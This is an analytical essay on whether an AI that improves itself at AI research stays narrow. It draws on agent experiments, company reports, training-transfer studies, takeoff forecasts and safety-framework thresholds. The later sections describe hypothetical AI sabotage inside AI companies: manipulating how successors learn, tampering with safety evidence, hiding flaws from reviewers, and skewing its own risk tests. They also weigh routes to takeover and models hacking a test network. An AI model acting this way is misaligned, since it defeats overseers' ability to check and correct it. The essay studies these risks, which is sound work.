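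Some results in single fields are harder to explain by chance. After hyperagents practiced on physics, their life science score fell from 0.499 to 0.481, a drop of about five standard errors. With 96 such comparisons, chance could easily produce a few drops of two standard errors, but a drop of five would be surprising.

Chemistry scores fell in 16 of the 24 versions, and physics scores rose in 18. These counts are weak evidence of a real change, because all six versions of each system are compared with the same starting score. If a starting agent happened to do well in chemistry, all six of its successors would look worse.

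Practice on chemistry didn't reliably help with new chemistry tasks, where the four systems' scores changed by +0.2%, −8.1%, −0.7% and +1.8%. But the system that gained 0.2% in chemistry improved by 7.3% in physics. It had learned from chemistry to check its models under conditions like those of the final test, which helped on two physics tasks that required predictions beyond the range of the data.

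### A good rule in the wrong place

Xu and colleagues traced one of the losses to a rule that hyperagents had stored. During practice, the hyperagents had picked models that looked accurate in their own checks but did worse on the real test, a common problem called overfitting. They responded with a sensible rule, which was to submit the simplest model that scored within one standard error of the best.

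One of the new tasks was to predict the flow of carbon dioxide for every half hour of 2018, given that year's weather and data from three earlier years. The agents tested each model on each of the earlier years in turn, after fitting it to the other two. This gave only three results per model, so the standard error was large.

For example, suppose a model that uses the weather scores 60, 75 and 90 in the three years, and a simple table of past averages for each month and time of day scores 68. The model's average is 75, with a standard error of 8.7. Its lead of 7 is smaller than the standard error, so the rule selects the table. With twelve years of data and the same spread, the standard error would be about 4.3, and the rule would select the model.

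In the real task, two of the three runs submitted the table of averages, which ignored the weather. The third combined the table with a model that used the weather. All three scored below every run of the starting agent, which had no such rule and used the weather.

### A full budget or a bad habit?

This loss doesn't look like a resource trade-off. The agent could have avoided it by adding a condition to the rule, such as not applying it when there are few test results. The condition would add one sentence to the agent's memory and need not make it worse at anything else. The agents weren't short of compute either, since hyperagents used fewer tokens per task after this practice than before. Because the model's weights hadn't changed, deleting the rule would have restored the old behavior.

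Experiments by He point the same way. A model with 4 billion parameters revised its own instructions after seeing one of its mistakes, and its accuracy on 180 questions fell by 19 points on average. More than half of the newly wrong answers ran past the length limit, used the wrong format or had no final answer, often because the model had rewritten the line that told it how to answer. In a second study, where the harness supplied that line and the model couldn't change it, accuracy on new questions fell by a point or less. The two studies differ in other ways, but protecting that line probably prevented much of the drop.

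Better methods for choosing changes also help. *RRSI* (2026) limits which changes an agent proposes and keeps, so that it doesn't fit the quirks of one set of tests. These agents did better on new tasks and other benchmarks than agents that modified themselves without those limits, and they cost less to run. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) gave coding agents a shared memory of lessons from different kinds of programming. This raised their average score on six benchmarks by 3.7%, although some lessons made performance worse.

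These agents seem to have lost ability by applying lessons too widely, well before their harnesses ran out of room for more. Space could still become a limit, because the model can read only so much text at once, and a long enough list of coding rules could crowd out advice on chemistry. The negative correlation in the RSI-Env results is the main reason to doubt that misapplied lessons explain the losses. A harness that switches between the best agent for GPQA Diamond and the best one for SimpleQA could test this explanation.

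### What fixed weights leave untested

When an agent rewrites its code but its model's weights stay fixed, new skills can't crowd out old ones in the network, and training can't erase anything. The experiments on forgetting suggest that crowding and erasure are the more serious threats to a system's other abilities. Fixed weights also limit the gains, since a new harness can't make the model itself better at chemistry.

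The RSI-Env run with the knowledge goal is one of the few in which an agent changed both its harness and its model's weights. It first rewrote its harness, which raised its SimpleQA score from 82% to 85%. Using the new harness, it then wrote 48 training examples and trained its model on them, which raised the score to 88%. By the end, its GPQA Diamond score had fallen by 12 points. Qu and colleagues report only the SimpleQA score for the agent after the harness rewrite and before training, so the GPQA Diamond loss could have come from the new harness, from forgetting during training, or from both.

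An agent can also edit its weights directly, without training. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let an agent with 27 billion parameters do this between sessions of work in a simulated household. The agent found that about a third of its steps were wasted because it reasoned up to the length limit without acting. It identified a pattern of activity in its network that correlated with overlong replies, and changed one table of weights to make such replies less likely.

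The agent kept the edit only after comparing its edited and unedited versions on practice tasks that the researchers had held back until then. On new household tasks, its success rate rose from 41.6% to 45.2%. In three other sessions, it made no change that passed the check. The check used only household tasks, so it could have missed harm to performance on other kinds of tasks. For example, replying more briefly helps an agent find an alarm clock and carry it to a lamp, but it might hurt on a chemistry problem that takes a long chain of reasoning.

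## Does AI research need broad ability, and does it produce it?

The agents in those experiments improved themselves by editing files or, at most, adjusting some weights. Designing a successor is a much larger job, and a lot of it isn't programming. If AI research takes broad ability, then a system that does it extremely well can't be bad at nearly everything else, and the confinement claim fails for any system that builds its own successors. Even if narrow skill is enough, getting better at AI research might also produce other abilities, or enable a system to build them.

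### What AI researchers spend their time on

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks that make up research at a leading AI company. They fall into six groups: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running the experiments, analyzing the results, and communicating. Each task is rated from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement). The researchers split a task in two whenever AI seemed likely to take over one half long before the other.

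They also warn that AI systems may not need to do every task on the list. People write memos to tell each other what they have found, but AI systems may have other ways to share it. Human researchers may do some of these tasks only because human organizations need them, so an AI system could lack some of the abilities they require and still do the research.

For a rough calculation, suppose a research project takes 100 hours, split among tasks using the invented figures in the table. Suppose also that AI makes coding and running experiments ten times faster, while the other tasks take as long as before.

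| Part of the work | Hours before | Hours after |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 35 | 3.5 |
| Running experiments | 25 | 2.5 |
| Choosing questions | 10 | 10 |
| Judging results | 15 | 15 |
| Managing people | 5 | 5 |
| Obtaining chips | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **100** | **46** |

The project is only about 2.2 times faster (100 / 46), although 60% of the work has become ten times faster. The four unchanged parts used to take 40% of the time and now take 87%. In general, if a share s of the work becomes k times faster, the whole becomes

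1 / (1 − s + s/k)

times faster. With s at 60%, the result can never exceed 2.5, however large k is.

The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same work in the same proportions, which they probably wouldn't. If writing code takes almost no effort, they might write a detailed simulation before using scarce chips, and so need fewer experiments. Faster coding can also add work elsewhere. Anthropic found that as its staff and models produced more code, human review of that code became a new bottleneck.

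Some of the slow parts are hardly technical. In *Sundar Pichai*, Google's chief executive told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that the company's cloud business was giving up short-term revenue so that its researchers could have the computing power. Winning an argument over computing power inside a company takes different skills from writing a fast training program.

But the system doing the coding need not have those skills itself, because people can supply them. A model could be excellent at coding and experiments and remain very bad at negotiation, as long as a company negotiated for it. However, research then moves only as fast as the people do. A system that improved itself without any human help would need every skill in the table.

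### Separate services or one broad researcher

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks that narrow systems would be enough for AI research. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* covers, he predicts a large collection of AI services, each far better than people at its own job and useless at others. Evolution produced single bodies that can run, lift and fight, but engineers could build cars, cranes and guns separately. Similarly, several services could each help with one part of AI research, and people would combine the results. Somebody could in theory automate every part, but Drexler doesn't expect this to be the natural approach.

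The collection of services in this picture would be broad even though each service would be narrow. Drexler includes developing new services among the tasks that services can help with. If that works well, the collection can produce a chemistry service as soon as someone wants one. A researcher who tested only the service that improves training methods might think its abilities were confined to that task, and would miss what the whole collection could do.

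The review argues that narrow services are unlikely to cover every task. Some tasks, such as planning a defense against a nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from, and people seem to handle them with common sense built up from thousands of other subjects. Choosing research questions may be a task of this kind, since nobody has a large set of examples of what to do when the current way of training models stops working. Drexler accepts that some services will need broad knowledge and the ability to reason across subjects, but he maintains that they need not be agents that pursue goals in the world. That distinction may matter a great deal for safety.

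AI companies have so far mostly used general models for research instead of building a separate one for each task. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes an example from Anthropic's presentation to investors. Moving Anthropic's models to a new type of chip used to take dozens of engineers several months, but when the company started using AMD chips, its Mythos model got Claude running on them in three days with almost no human help.

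In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett (2025) argue that research takes very broad ability because research jobs include much more than abstract reasoning. Scientists also operate equipment, supervise staff and coordinate projects that last for months. An AI that could do all of this could probably do most other jobs too, so Erdil and Barnett expect AI to spread through much of the economy before it fully automates research.

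This is a strong argument about scientists in general, but AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers. An automated AI researcher wouldn't have to handle glassware, and it might not have to supervise anybody, although coordinating thousands of copies of itself could be just as difficult. The argument also concerns only full automation, so it is consistent with a long period in which AI does most of the technical work and people do the rest.

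In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine a feedback loop that would need less breadth. They imagine AI systems that can do all the research on AI software while the supply of chips stays fixed. Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who then improve the software further. Whether this speeds up depends on r, the number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

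If r is 1.2, doubling the quality of the software requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or about 1.78. The AI researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 1.78 / 2, or 89%, as long as the last. If r is 0.8, the factor is 2.38 and each doubling takes 19% longer than the last. Progress therefore accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when r is below it. Eth and Davidson think r may well be above 1, but they acknowledge that the estimates are uncertain and that a shortage of chips for experiments could slow the loop.

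This loop requires no laboratory, factory or knowledge of chemistry, so of these positions it is the most favourable to the confinement claim. The AI systems must still choose questions and judge results, since both are part of software research. A narrow system could run the loop if it can learn good research judgement from AI experiments alone, but it would stall if that judgement comes from knowing a lot about many subjects.

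### What AI companies reported in 2026

*When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports that some observers see the growing use of AI in research as evidence that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Reports from inside AI companies give some idea of which parts of the work AI has taken over.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI had not significantly accelerated AI research from end to end, and that humans remained involved even though AI was automating some components. According to a Russian account of the report, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, and the share of code changes that people handed over entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in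 September. Tamindir's *Google, Kendi Gemini Modelleri İçin Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Başladı* (2026) explains that the other 88% or so needed human steering or a direct human contribution.

An agent can evidently write most of the code in a change and still need someone to direct it. People at Google DeepMind also remained central to choosing research directions, designing experiments and finding out why training runs went wrong.

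The finding of no significant acceleration doesn't rule out a useful speed-up. Google DeepMind combines 92 tests into an index of its models' capabilities. After April 1, 2026, the index rose by 0.118 points a month, compared with 0.091 before. That is 30% faster, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The index also rises when the company buys more chips. Google DeepMind gave extra investment and computing power as the reason that Argon scored above the trend.

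The company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more confident at the end of November. He told the Financial Times that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in Google's models, as Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. He also said that human oversight would remain essential, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). His claim about self-improvement could be consistent with the October report, because three more Gemini models came out after Argon and AI may have helped more with those. But he offered no new measurement of research speed in the interview.

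Sundar Pichai did give figures, reported in Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*. In the four weeks after Argon's launch, Google's engineers submitted 30% more code changes and had to reverse a third fewer. The figures cover only four weeks and again concern coding, where few people dispute that AI helps.

Anthropic's figures show more clearly how much the parts of research differ. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that these numbers depend on how much room for improvement the original program had, but the gap between the latest model and a person is still large. However, the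 task has a fixed goal, and success can be tested automatically.

In a less restricted project, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weak model supervise a stronger one. The score was how much they closed the gap between the stronger model's performance with only the weak supervisor and its performance with correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a total of 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The solution also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, so improvements in AI can fail to generalize even within AI research.

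Anthropic also tested research judgement more directly. It found 129 moments when a researcher had chosen poorly, showed its models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. A separate copy of Claude that could see how the work turned out compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It judged the best model's suggestion better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On another 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

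The 64% is therefore weak evidence of who has the better judgement overall. If one decision in ten were a wrong turn, a model that won 64% of those and 20% of the rest would win about 24% of all decisions. Such a model might still be very useful for second opinions if somebody could tell when to listen to it.

Anthropic thinks weak judgement would slow research only a little. It believes that most progress comes from small steps, like scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work. If setting direction took 5% of the work and stayed at human speed while everything else became 50 times faster, research would speed up by a factor of about 14. In the table's invented hours, 40% of the work stays at human speed, so the speedup could not reach 3. Much of the disagreement about acceleration is therefore about how much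 of the work would stay at human speed, and companies haven't published good estimates of that.

OpenAI found that by August 2026 its research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. People still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. That could be because the agents are poor at planning, because researchers prefer to do it themselves, or because good plans can be very short. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time.

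In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, suggests a reason that judgement is difficult to automate. Agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error on a fixed test. The best researchers make many ideas work together while watching many numbers, which Lambert considers a very different skill. He says that in the later stages of training, more than 90% of the difficulty is in getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other tasks. He doubts that models that improve at some tasks will necessarily improve at building models.

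If Lambert is right, AI research can need broad ability for another reason. A company that wants its next model to be good at chemistry, law and conversation needs researchers who can tell when the model has got worse at one of them. A system trying only to produce a better self-improver could ignore those subjects, which would make its research easier.

Benchmark scores don't establish how much of this work AI can do. One popular measure is the length of the tasks that AI can complete, but Epoch AI points out that the tests behind it leave out many of the tasks and complexities of research. Fine-tuning a small language model is very different from coordinating five projects at once, in a million lines of code, with no clear criterion for success. Epoch AI acknowledges that its own list of tasks may also be incomplete.

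In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) also warn that benchmarks may not reflect how much real research AI can automate. They propose tracking the extent of automation and its effects on AI progress and on people's ability to oversee the research.

The companies' reports give good evidence that AI research takes more than coding, but much less evidence that it takes ability outside AI research. Choosing good AI experiments might be a specialized skill that a system could have without knowing any chemistry. Studying current models can't settle this, because their developers train them on nearly every subject.

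### Does training on mathematics and code improve other abilities?

A better approach is to train models on narrow material and see which other abilities improve. Mathematics and code are the obvious choices, because AI research uses both and a computer can check the answers.

Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2024), in *To Code, or Not To Code?*, trained language models with and without code in the first stage of training. Compared with training on text alone, adding code raised scores by up to 8.2% on reasoning in ordinary language and 4.2% on world knowledge, and made performance on code up to twelve times better. The other abilities rose with coding, but by far less, which gives some support to loose tracking and none to strict tracking. A model trained only on code did much worse on general knowledge, which is unsurprising given how little other text was in its training data.

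In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) varied the amount of code in the training data in two ways. One set of experiments kept the total amount of data the same, so more code meant less ordinary text. The other removed this trade-off by keeping the amount of text the same and adding code to it. More code helped with mathematics and with tasks that require structured output, such as translating a sentence into a logical formula. It could make models worse at tasks that depend on grammar or on knowledge of the real world.

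Those experiments concern the first stage of training. A self-improving system would probably start from a model that already had broad training and then practice further. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 models with extra training in reasoning. They measured transfer by dividing the percentage gain on other tasks by the percentage gain on mathematics. If a model's mathematics score rose from 40 to 60 (a 50% gain) and its science score rose from 50 to 55 (a 10% gain), the transfer would be 10 / 50, or 20%. Most of the models that did well at mathematics did not transfer their gains to other kinds of task.

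The models differed in many ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment, training a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone with different methods. Reinforcement learning improved the model in other areas too, while supervised fine-tuning often weakened its general abilities and moved its internal representations and choice of words further from the original. Chen and colleagues also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning. Improvement in other subjects is a stronger result than reduced forgetting.

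The results also depend on what a model has already learned. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, used reinforcement learning in six areas. Mathematics, code and science, which models see a lot of in early training, improved easily when a model practiced in other areas. Logic puzzles, simulation and reasoning about tables, which models see much less of, mostly improved only when the model practiced on them directly.

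This suggests that practice in one subject often brings out abilities the model had already partly learned in earlier training. If so, a self-improver that began as a general language model would probably get somewhat better at chemistry as it practiced mathematics and code, but only as far as the chemistry it had read allowed. A successor trained from scratch on code alone would have much less ability to bring out, because it would lack the broad data that broad ability comes from.

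None of these studies trained a model on AI research itself, which includes planning experiments and interpreting noisy results. Those skills seem closer than equation-solving to what a chemist needs, so training on AI research might transfer more to chemistry.

### Building a missing ability when feedback is slow

A system whose ability in chemistry didn't improve by itself could still try to improve it. Chalmers's H′ and Bostrom's amplification claim both rest on this possibility. A system that is strong at AI research is the best candidate to do this, either by training itself in chemistry or by making a separate specialist.

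AI research produces ways to train models with less computing, which help with almost any subject. In the investor presentation that Willison quotes, Anthropic describes its discoveries as "compute multipliers". If a model of a certain quality takes 100 units of computing to train, a 4x multiplier reduces that to 25. A second 4x multiplier would reduce it to 6.25 if it combined fully with the first. A self-improving system might look for such multipliers only to make better self-improvers, but many of them would also reduce the computing needed to train a model that is good at chemistry.

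However, a compute multiplier doesn't supply chemical measurements. The next table uses invented figures to show how much this can matter. It assumes that a system needs 100,000 graded attempts to become good at a skill.

| Skill | Time to mark one attempt | Attempts at once | Total time | Total time if 1,000 attempts are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing code | 1 minute | 1,000 | 1.7 hours | 1 minute |
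| Designing catalysts | 1 day | 100 | 2.7 years | 10 days |
| Negotiating contracts | 1 year | 100 | 1,000 years | 10 years |

Faster computers make no difference to the second and third rows, because the system is waiting for reactions to finish and for contracts to succeed or fail. It could build more reactors, but it can't easily find thousands of companies willing to let it practice on their contracts.

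The last column is where skill at AI research would matter most. Finding ways to learn from fewer examples is a problem in AI research, and much better methods are possible, because people become decent negotiators with far fewer than 100,000 contracts. A system that discovered how to learn from as few examples as people do would remove much of the obstacle in both chemistry and negotiation. It could also study what chemists have already written, or practice in a simulation. But simulations work best where the science is well understood, and a system can easily learn to exploit a simulation's mistakes.

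Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes validating ideas from current AI as a new bottleneck in science. Anthropic similarly argues that greater intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use. A system can propose better drug candidates and design better trials, but researchers still have to wait for the results.

Subjective skills pose a different problem, because the scores may be wrong. Lambert thinks AI writing has stopped improving much because readers' preferences conflict. The review of Drexler's book mentions Paul Christiano's related worry that AI will be better at increasing measurable quantities, such as clicks on a website, than at providing real value to its visitors. By the same reasoning, a self-improving AI could train a negotiator on the number of contracts signed and end up with one that agrees to terrible terms.

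A self-improver might also prefer work that resembles its own to better work by people. That bias would make it a poor judge of the specialists it built. For example, it might approve a bad negotiator because the negotiator's writing resembled its own.

Still, AI has learned skills that once looked too subjective to train. Anthropic mentions explaining why a joke is funny and understanding what other people believe, and suggests that AI may likewise be bad at research taste for a time and then become good at it. These examples show that AI can improve at a skill even without exact scores. But people supplied the text and the training methods, so the examples don't show an AI system building an ability it lacked.

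A self-improving system could also hire people. Chemists could run its experiments, and experienced negotiators could grade its attempts at negotiation. This would shorten the wait for results and help correct any bias in its own grading, provided it had money and could explain what it wanted.

### From superhuman AI research to everything else

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has made numerical estimates of the gap between great skill at AI research and great skill at everything. In the takeoff forecast that accompanied its *AI 2027* scenario (2025), the group defines a *superhuman AI researcher* as a system that can do the job of the best human AI researcher, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. A *superintelligent AI researcher* is vastly better than the best human at AI research. An *artificial superintelligence* is much better than the best human at every cognitive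 task, such as designing a catalyst or planning a negotiation.

The forecast first estimates how long each step would take if only people did the research, working on software with no increase in computing power. It then divides that time by how much AI speeds up progress at each stage. The last two columns of the table show this calculation, first with the speedup fixed at its starting value and then with it rising steadily as the research advances.

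| Step | Years for people alone | Speed-up from AI, start to end | Time at starting speed | Time with rising speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 times | 9 months | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 times | 4.6 months | 1.9 months |

The second row describes a system much like the uneven self-improver in the confinement claim, since it is vastly better than people at AI research but not yet better at everything. The forecasters think human researchers would need most of a century to close that gap. They expect it to close quickly only because AI would do the research so fast.

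The estimates of 19 and 95 years are very uncertain judgements, and nobody has experience with systems of this kind. The speed-ups matter at least as much as these estimates. For research to go 250 times faster, no more than 0.4% of the original work can still take as long as before, unless the AI finds a way to avoid doing that work. If AI made research only 10 times faster, the 95 years would become 9.5 years. With the 2.2-fold speed-up from the earlier example, they would become 43 years.

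The forecast also treats the whole gap as a matter of software research, which AI can speed up. Suppose 1 of the 95 years was spent waiting for laboratory results, and AI could not shorten that wait. At 250 times normal speed, the other 94 years would take four and a half months. The whole step would then take more than sixteen months, twelve of them spent waiting for the laboratory.

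## What would an uneven self-improving system mean for catastrophic risk?

If the gap took years to close, there would be a system far better than any person at AI research and poor at nearly everything else. How dangerous that would be depends on the kind of catastrophe. To take over the world by itself, the system would need most of the superpowers Bostrom describes, including strategy, persuasion and hacking. People who wanted its help with a biological weapon would need much less from it, because they could do the planning and physical work themselves.

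The last three rows of the table are based on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing several catastrophic risks. The final column is a rough judgement about a system that is strong only at AI research.

| Route to catastrophe | What the system needs | Would an AI research specialist have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over by itself | Strategy, persuasion, hacking, and physical work or people to do it | Only in part |
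| Helping people make a chemical or biological weapon | Expertise in chemistry or biology | Probably not |
| Sabotage inside an AI company | Access to important systems, some autonomy, and the ability to hide what it does | Probably |
| Speeding up AI development | Ability at AI research | Yes |

The sabotage row covers Anthropic's concern that AI systems working inside AI companies could manipulate how their successors learn, or tamper with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. A system that specialized in AI research would be well placed to do this. It would have to deceive its reviewers, but hiding a flaw in training code probably takes programming skill more than negotiating skill. It would also need a motive, which a capability profile doesn't measure.

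### A powerful tool with visible weaknesses

The reassuring view is that an uneven self-improving system would be little more than a powerful tool. If it couldn't plan a campaign, win people over or run a factory, it would need people to do these things, and they could refuse. Tests would also reveal its weaknesses, so its developers would know roughly which dangers they didn't have to worry about.

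AI companies already reason in this way. Under Anthropic's policy, a company's argument that its AI won't commit serious sabotage may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations". Current models do have visible weaknesses. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes an exercise in which teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific tasks. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analyzing data, but it overestimated the novelty of a minor variation on existing work.

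In the same exercise, though, 27 of 32 participants said they couldn't have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Despite its poor judgement, the model was very useful to people who had judgement of their own. So a system's weaknesses limit what it can do alone much more than what people can do with it.

A low test score can also understate what a system can do. Several agents in the self-rewriting experiments scored zero only because they gave their answers in the wrong format. Anthropic also warns that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments and could then manipulate the results. A system that specializes in AI research might well write the tests meant to reveal its own limits.

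### What its makers could build with it

Developers of an AI specialized in AI research could use it to build more general systems. Whether it could supply the missing abilities depends on data and feedback as well as research skill, but the developers would have a strong incentive to try, since customers also want help with law and chemistry. If they succeeded, the first system's lack of chemistry knowledge would only have delayed the development of an AI with dangerous chemistry skills.

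The delay might be short. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* points out that a burst of AI progress would leave less time to deal with every other AI risk. It quotes a warning in OpenAI's 2023 framework that a burst of gains "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react".

Suppose a dangerous capability is three years away and the safeguards against it will take one year to develop, which leaves two years to spare. If AI research becomes five times faster and work on safeguards doesn't speed up, the capability arrives after about seven months, five months before the safeguards are ready. If both become five times faster, the safeguards are still ready first.

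An uneven profile therefore creates its own risk. A system could be excellent at making models more capable but much less useful for making them safe, particularly if safety work depends more on judgement and less on scores that a computer can check. The risk also depends on how much effort goes into safety. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, safety work received about 6% of the computing that Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026. For research that AI itself was driving, the share was about 12%. Anthropic considers these estimates conservative and notes that some safety research relies more on people than on computing.

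### Chalmers on limited systems

Chalmers considered limiting an AI's capacities as a safety measure. His example is a system that answers questions or carries out specified tasks but has no goals of its own. He thought it might pose fewer risks than an autonomous system, at least with a responsible controller, and could be a useful first step. He wasn't sure anyone could build a very capable system of this kind, because the best path to intelligence might be through general intelligence.

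His main objection was that the arrangement would probably be unstable in the long run. Sooner or later someone would build an AI with capacities like ours, if only by emulating a human brain, and people would then have to deal with autonomous AI anyway.

Chalmers's limited system lacks goals rather than chemistry, but the objection applies to both. Even if a company's AI researcher stayed narrow forever, the company could still face a general system that a rival had built. Leading AI companies already build mostly general models, so a narrow self-improver would have broad systems to improve as soon as it was built.

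### The skills nearest to AI research

A system that excelled at AI research would almost certainly excel at programming too, and probably at a good deal of mathematics, and both skills can be dangerous on their own. In a UK AI Security Institute test reported in December 2026, two general-purpose OpenAI models took control of a hardened simulated company network in every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models' safeguards were off, and nobody was actively defending the network. In a joint statement the same month, OpenAI and Anthropic said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though they saw no immediate threat to the public.

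These models are broad, so a narrow one might not have the same abilities. But The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute sees skill at cyberattacks as increasingly a by-product of improvements in autonomy and programming. A self-improving system would need both autonomy and programming skill.

Claude Opus 5 is a partial test of whether a developer can prevent this. Anthropic avoided training it on cybersecurity tasks. Zvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, writes that the model was worse at combining several weaknesses into one attack than the company's stronger Mythos 5. But its overall ability at such dangerous tasks was much closer to Mythos 5's than to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Leaving the subject out of training evidently held the model back somewhat, though Zvi suspects its smaller size also mattered. He expects the approach to provide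 only a short delay.

This makes the narrow system look more capable of taking over by itself. It would probably be able to hack, and it might use stolen money to pay people to do physical work. But it would still have to decide whom to pay and for what, and keep them from becoming suspicious, so its lack of skill in strategy and persuasion would provide some protection.

### Could takeover be easier than self-improvement?

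KvmanThinking (2025) suggests in *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving* that an AI might be able to take over before it could safely improve itself, whereas the worry so far has been that self-improvement leads to dangerous abilities. An AI that changes its own weights may change its goals, which its current self wouldn't want. Preserving its goals would probably take a lot of difficult philosophy and introspection. KvmanThinking argues that an AI capable of this would already be clever enough to take over without improving itself.

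One commenter, faul_sname, replies that if 99 of 100 agents refuse to build a more capable successor because it wouldn't serve their goals, the hundredth will build it, either because it doesn't care or because it is wrong about what the successor will do. He adds that a present-day agent asked to speed up a piece of code does so without considering whether the code will help train a competitor. Another commenter, Josh Snider, agrees that the ability to take over will come first, but he expects companies to have their AI systems work on self-improvement as soon as they can.

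The argument is about self-improvement that preserves a system's goals, which is harder than self-improvement alone. It also depends on intelligence being a single scale, so that a system good enough at philosophy must also be good enough at conquest. If capabilities are separate, either could come first, and a system that is very good at examining its own goals might be very bad at persuading military leaders.

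The argument is still a useful warning about the opposite kind of uneven system, one that is excellent at strategy, persuasion and hacking but mediocre at AI research. Such a system could cause a catastrophe without ever improving itself, and anyone who watched only for self-improvement would miss the danger.

### Thresholds for AI research

AI companies' safety frameworks set capability thresholds at which a company is supposed to take stronger precautions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have a separate category for AI research, while Anthropic now includes it in a broader one.

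| Framework | Where AI research appears | What reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Its own category, "AI Self-improvement" | *High:* help equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer, compared with 2024. *Critical:* fully automated AI research |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Its own category, machine learning R&D | AI use makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past, or a model can fully automate any Google team working on improving AI at about the same cost |
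| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | Part of "Automated R&D in key domains", with energy, robotics and weapons development as other examples | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation |

The difference is smaller in practice than on paper because Anthropic tests only AI research for now, partly because models are probably strongest there and the ability is easier to assess. Anthropic also thinks that faster AI research alone could make the other threats develop very quickly. According to the policy history in Anthropic (2026), in March 2025 the company had two thresholds specifically for AI research, one for automating entry-level work and one for dramatically faster progress.

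The choice of measure matters more. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that "doubling" refers to progress in aggregate capabilities, not to researchers' productivity. Suppose that in a normal year a company triples both the computing it uses and the efficiency of its algorithms, a ninefold gain in total. At double the pace, it would make two years' worth of progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

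Productivity can increase by a much larger factor than the pace of benchmark progress. Anthropic staff who used its best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while the company's benchmark scores were rising about twice as fast as before.

A test of aggregate progress would be unlikely to detect the system in the confinement claim, because its aggregate capabilities would barely change if only its self-improvement ability rose. A test of whether it could replace AI researchers would detect it even if it were bad at chemistry. Other dangers also need separate thresholds. For example, OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold covers a model that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given "only a high level desired goal".

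### Warnings from an overall score

Suppose an index averages ten tests, one of them in AI research, and a company will act when the index reaches 60. If a system that scores 40 on every test improves to a perfect 100 in AI research and nothing else changes, its index rises only from 40 to 46. No further gain in AI research can raise the index.

An index can also make progress look broader than it is. If six of the ten tests were in coding and mathematics, and the system gained 50 points on each of those, the index would rise from 40 to 70 even if the system's scores on the other four hadn't changed. Such errors are less likely with today's models, because of their strong general factor, than with a system that had specialized in improving itself.

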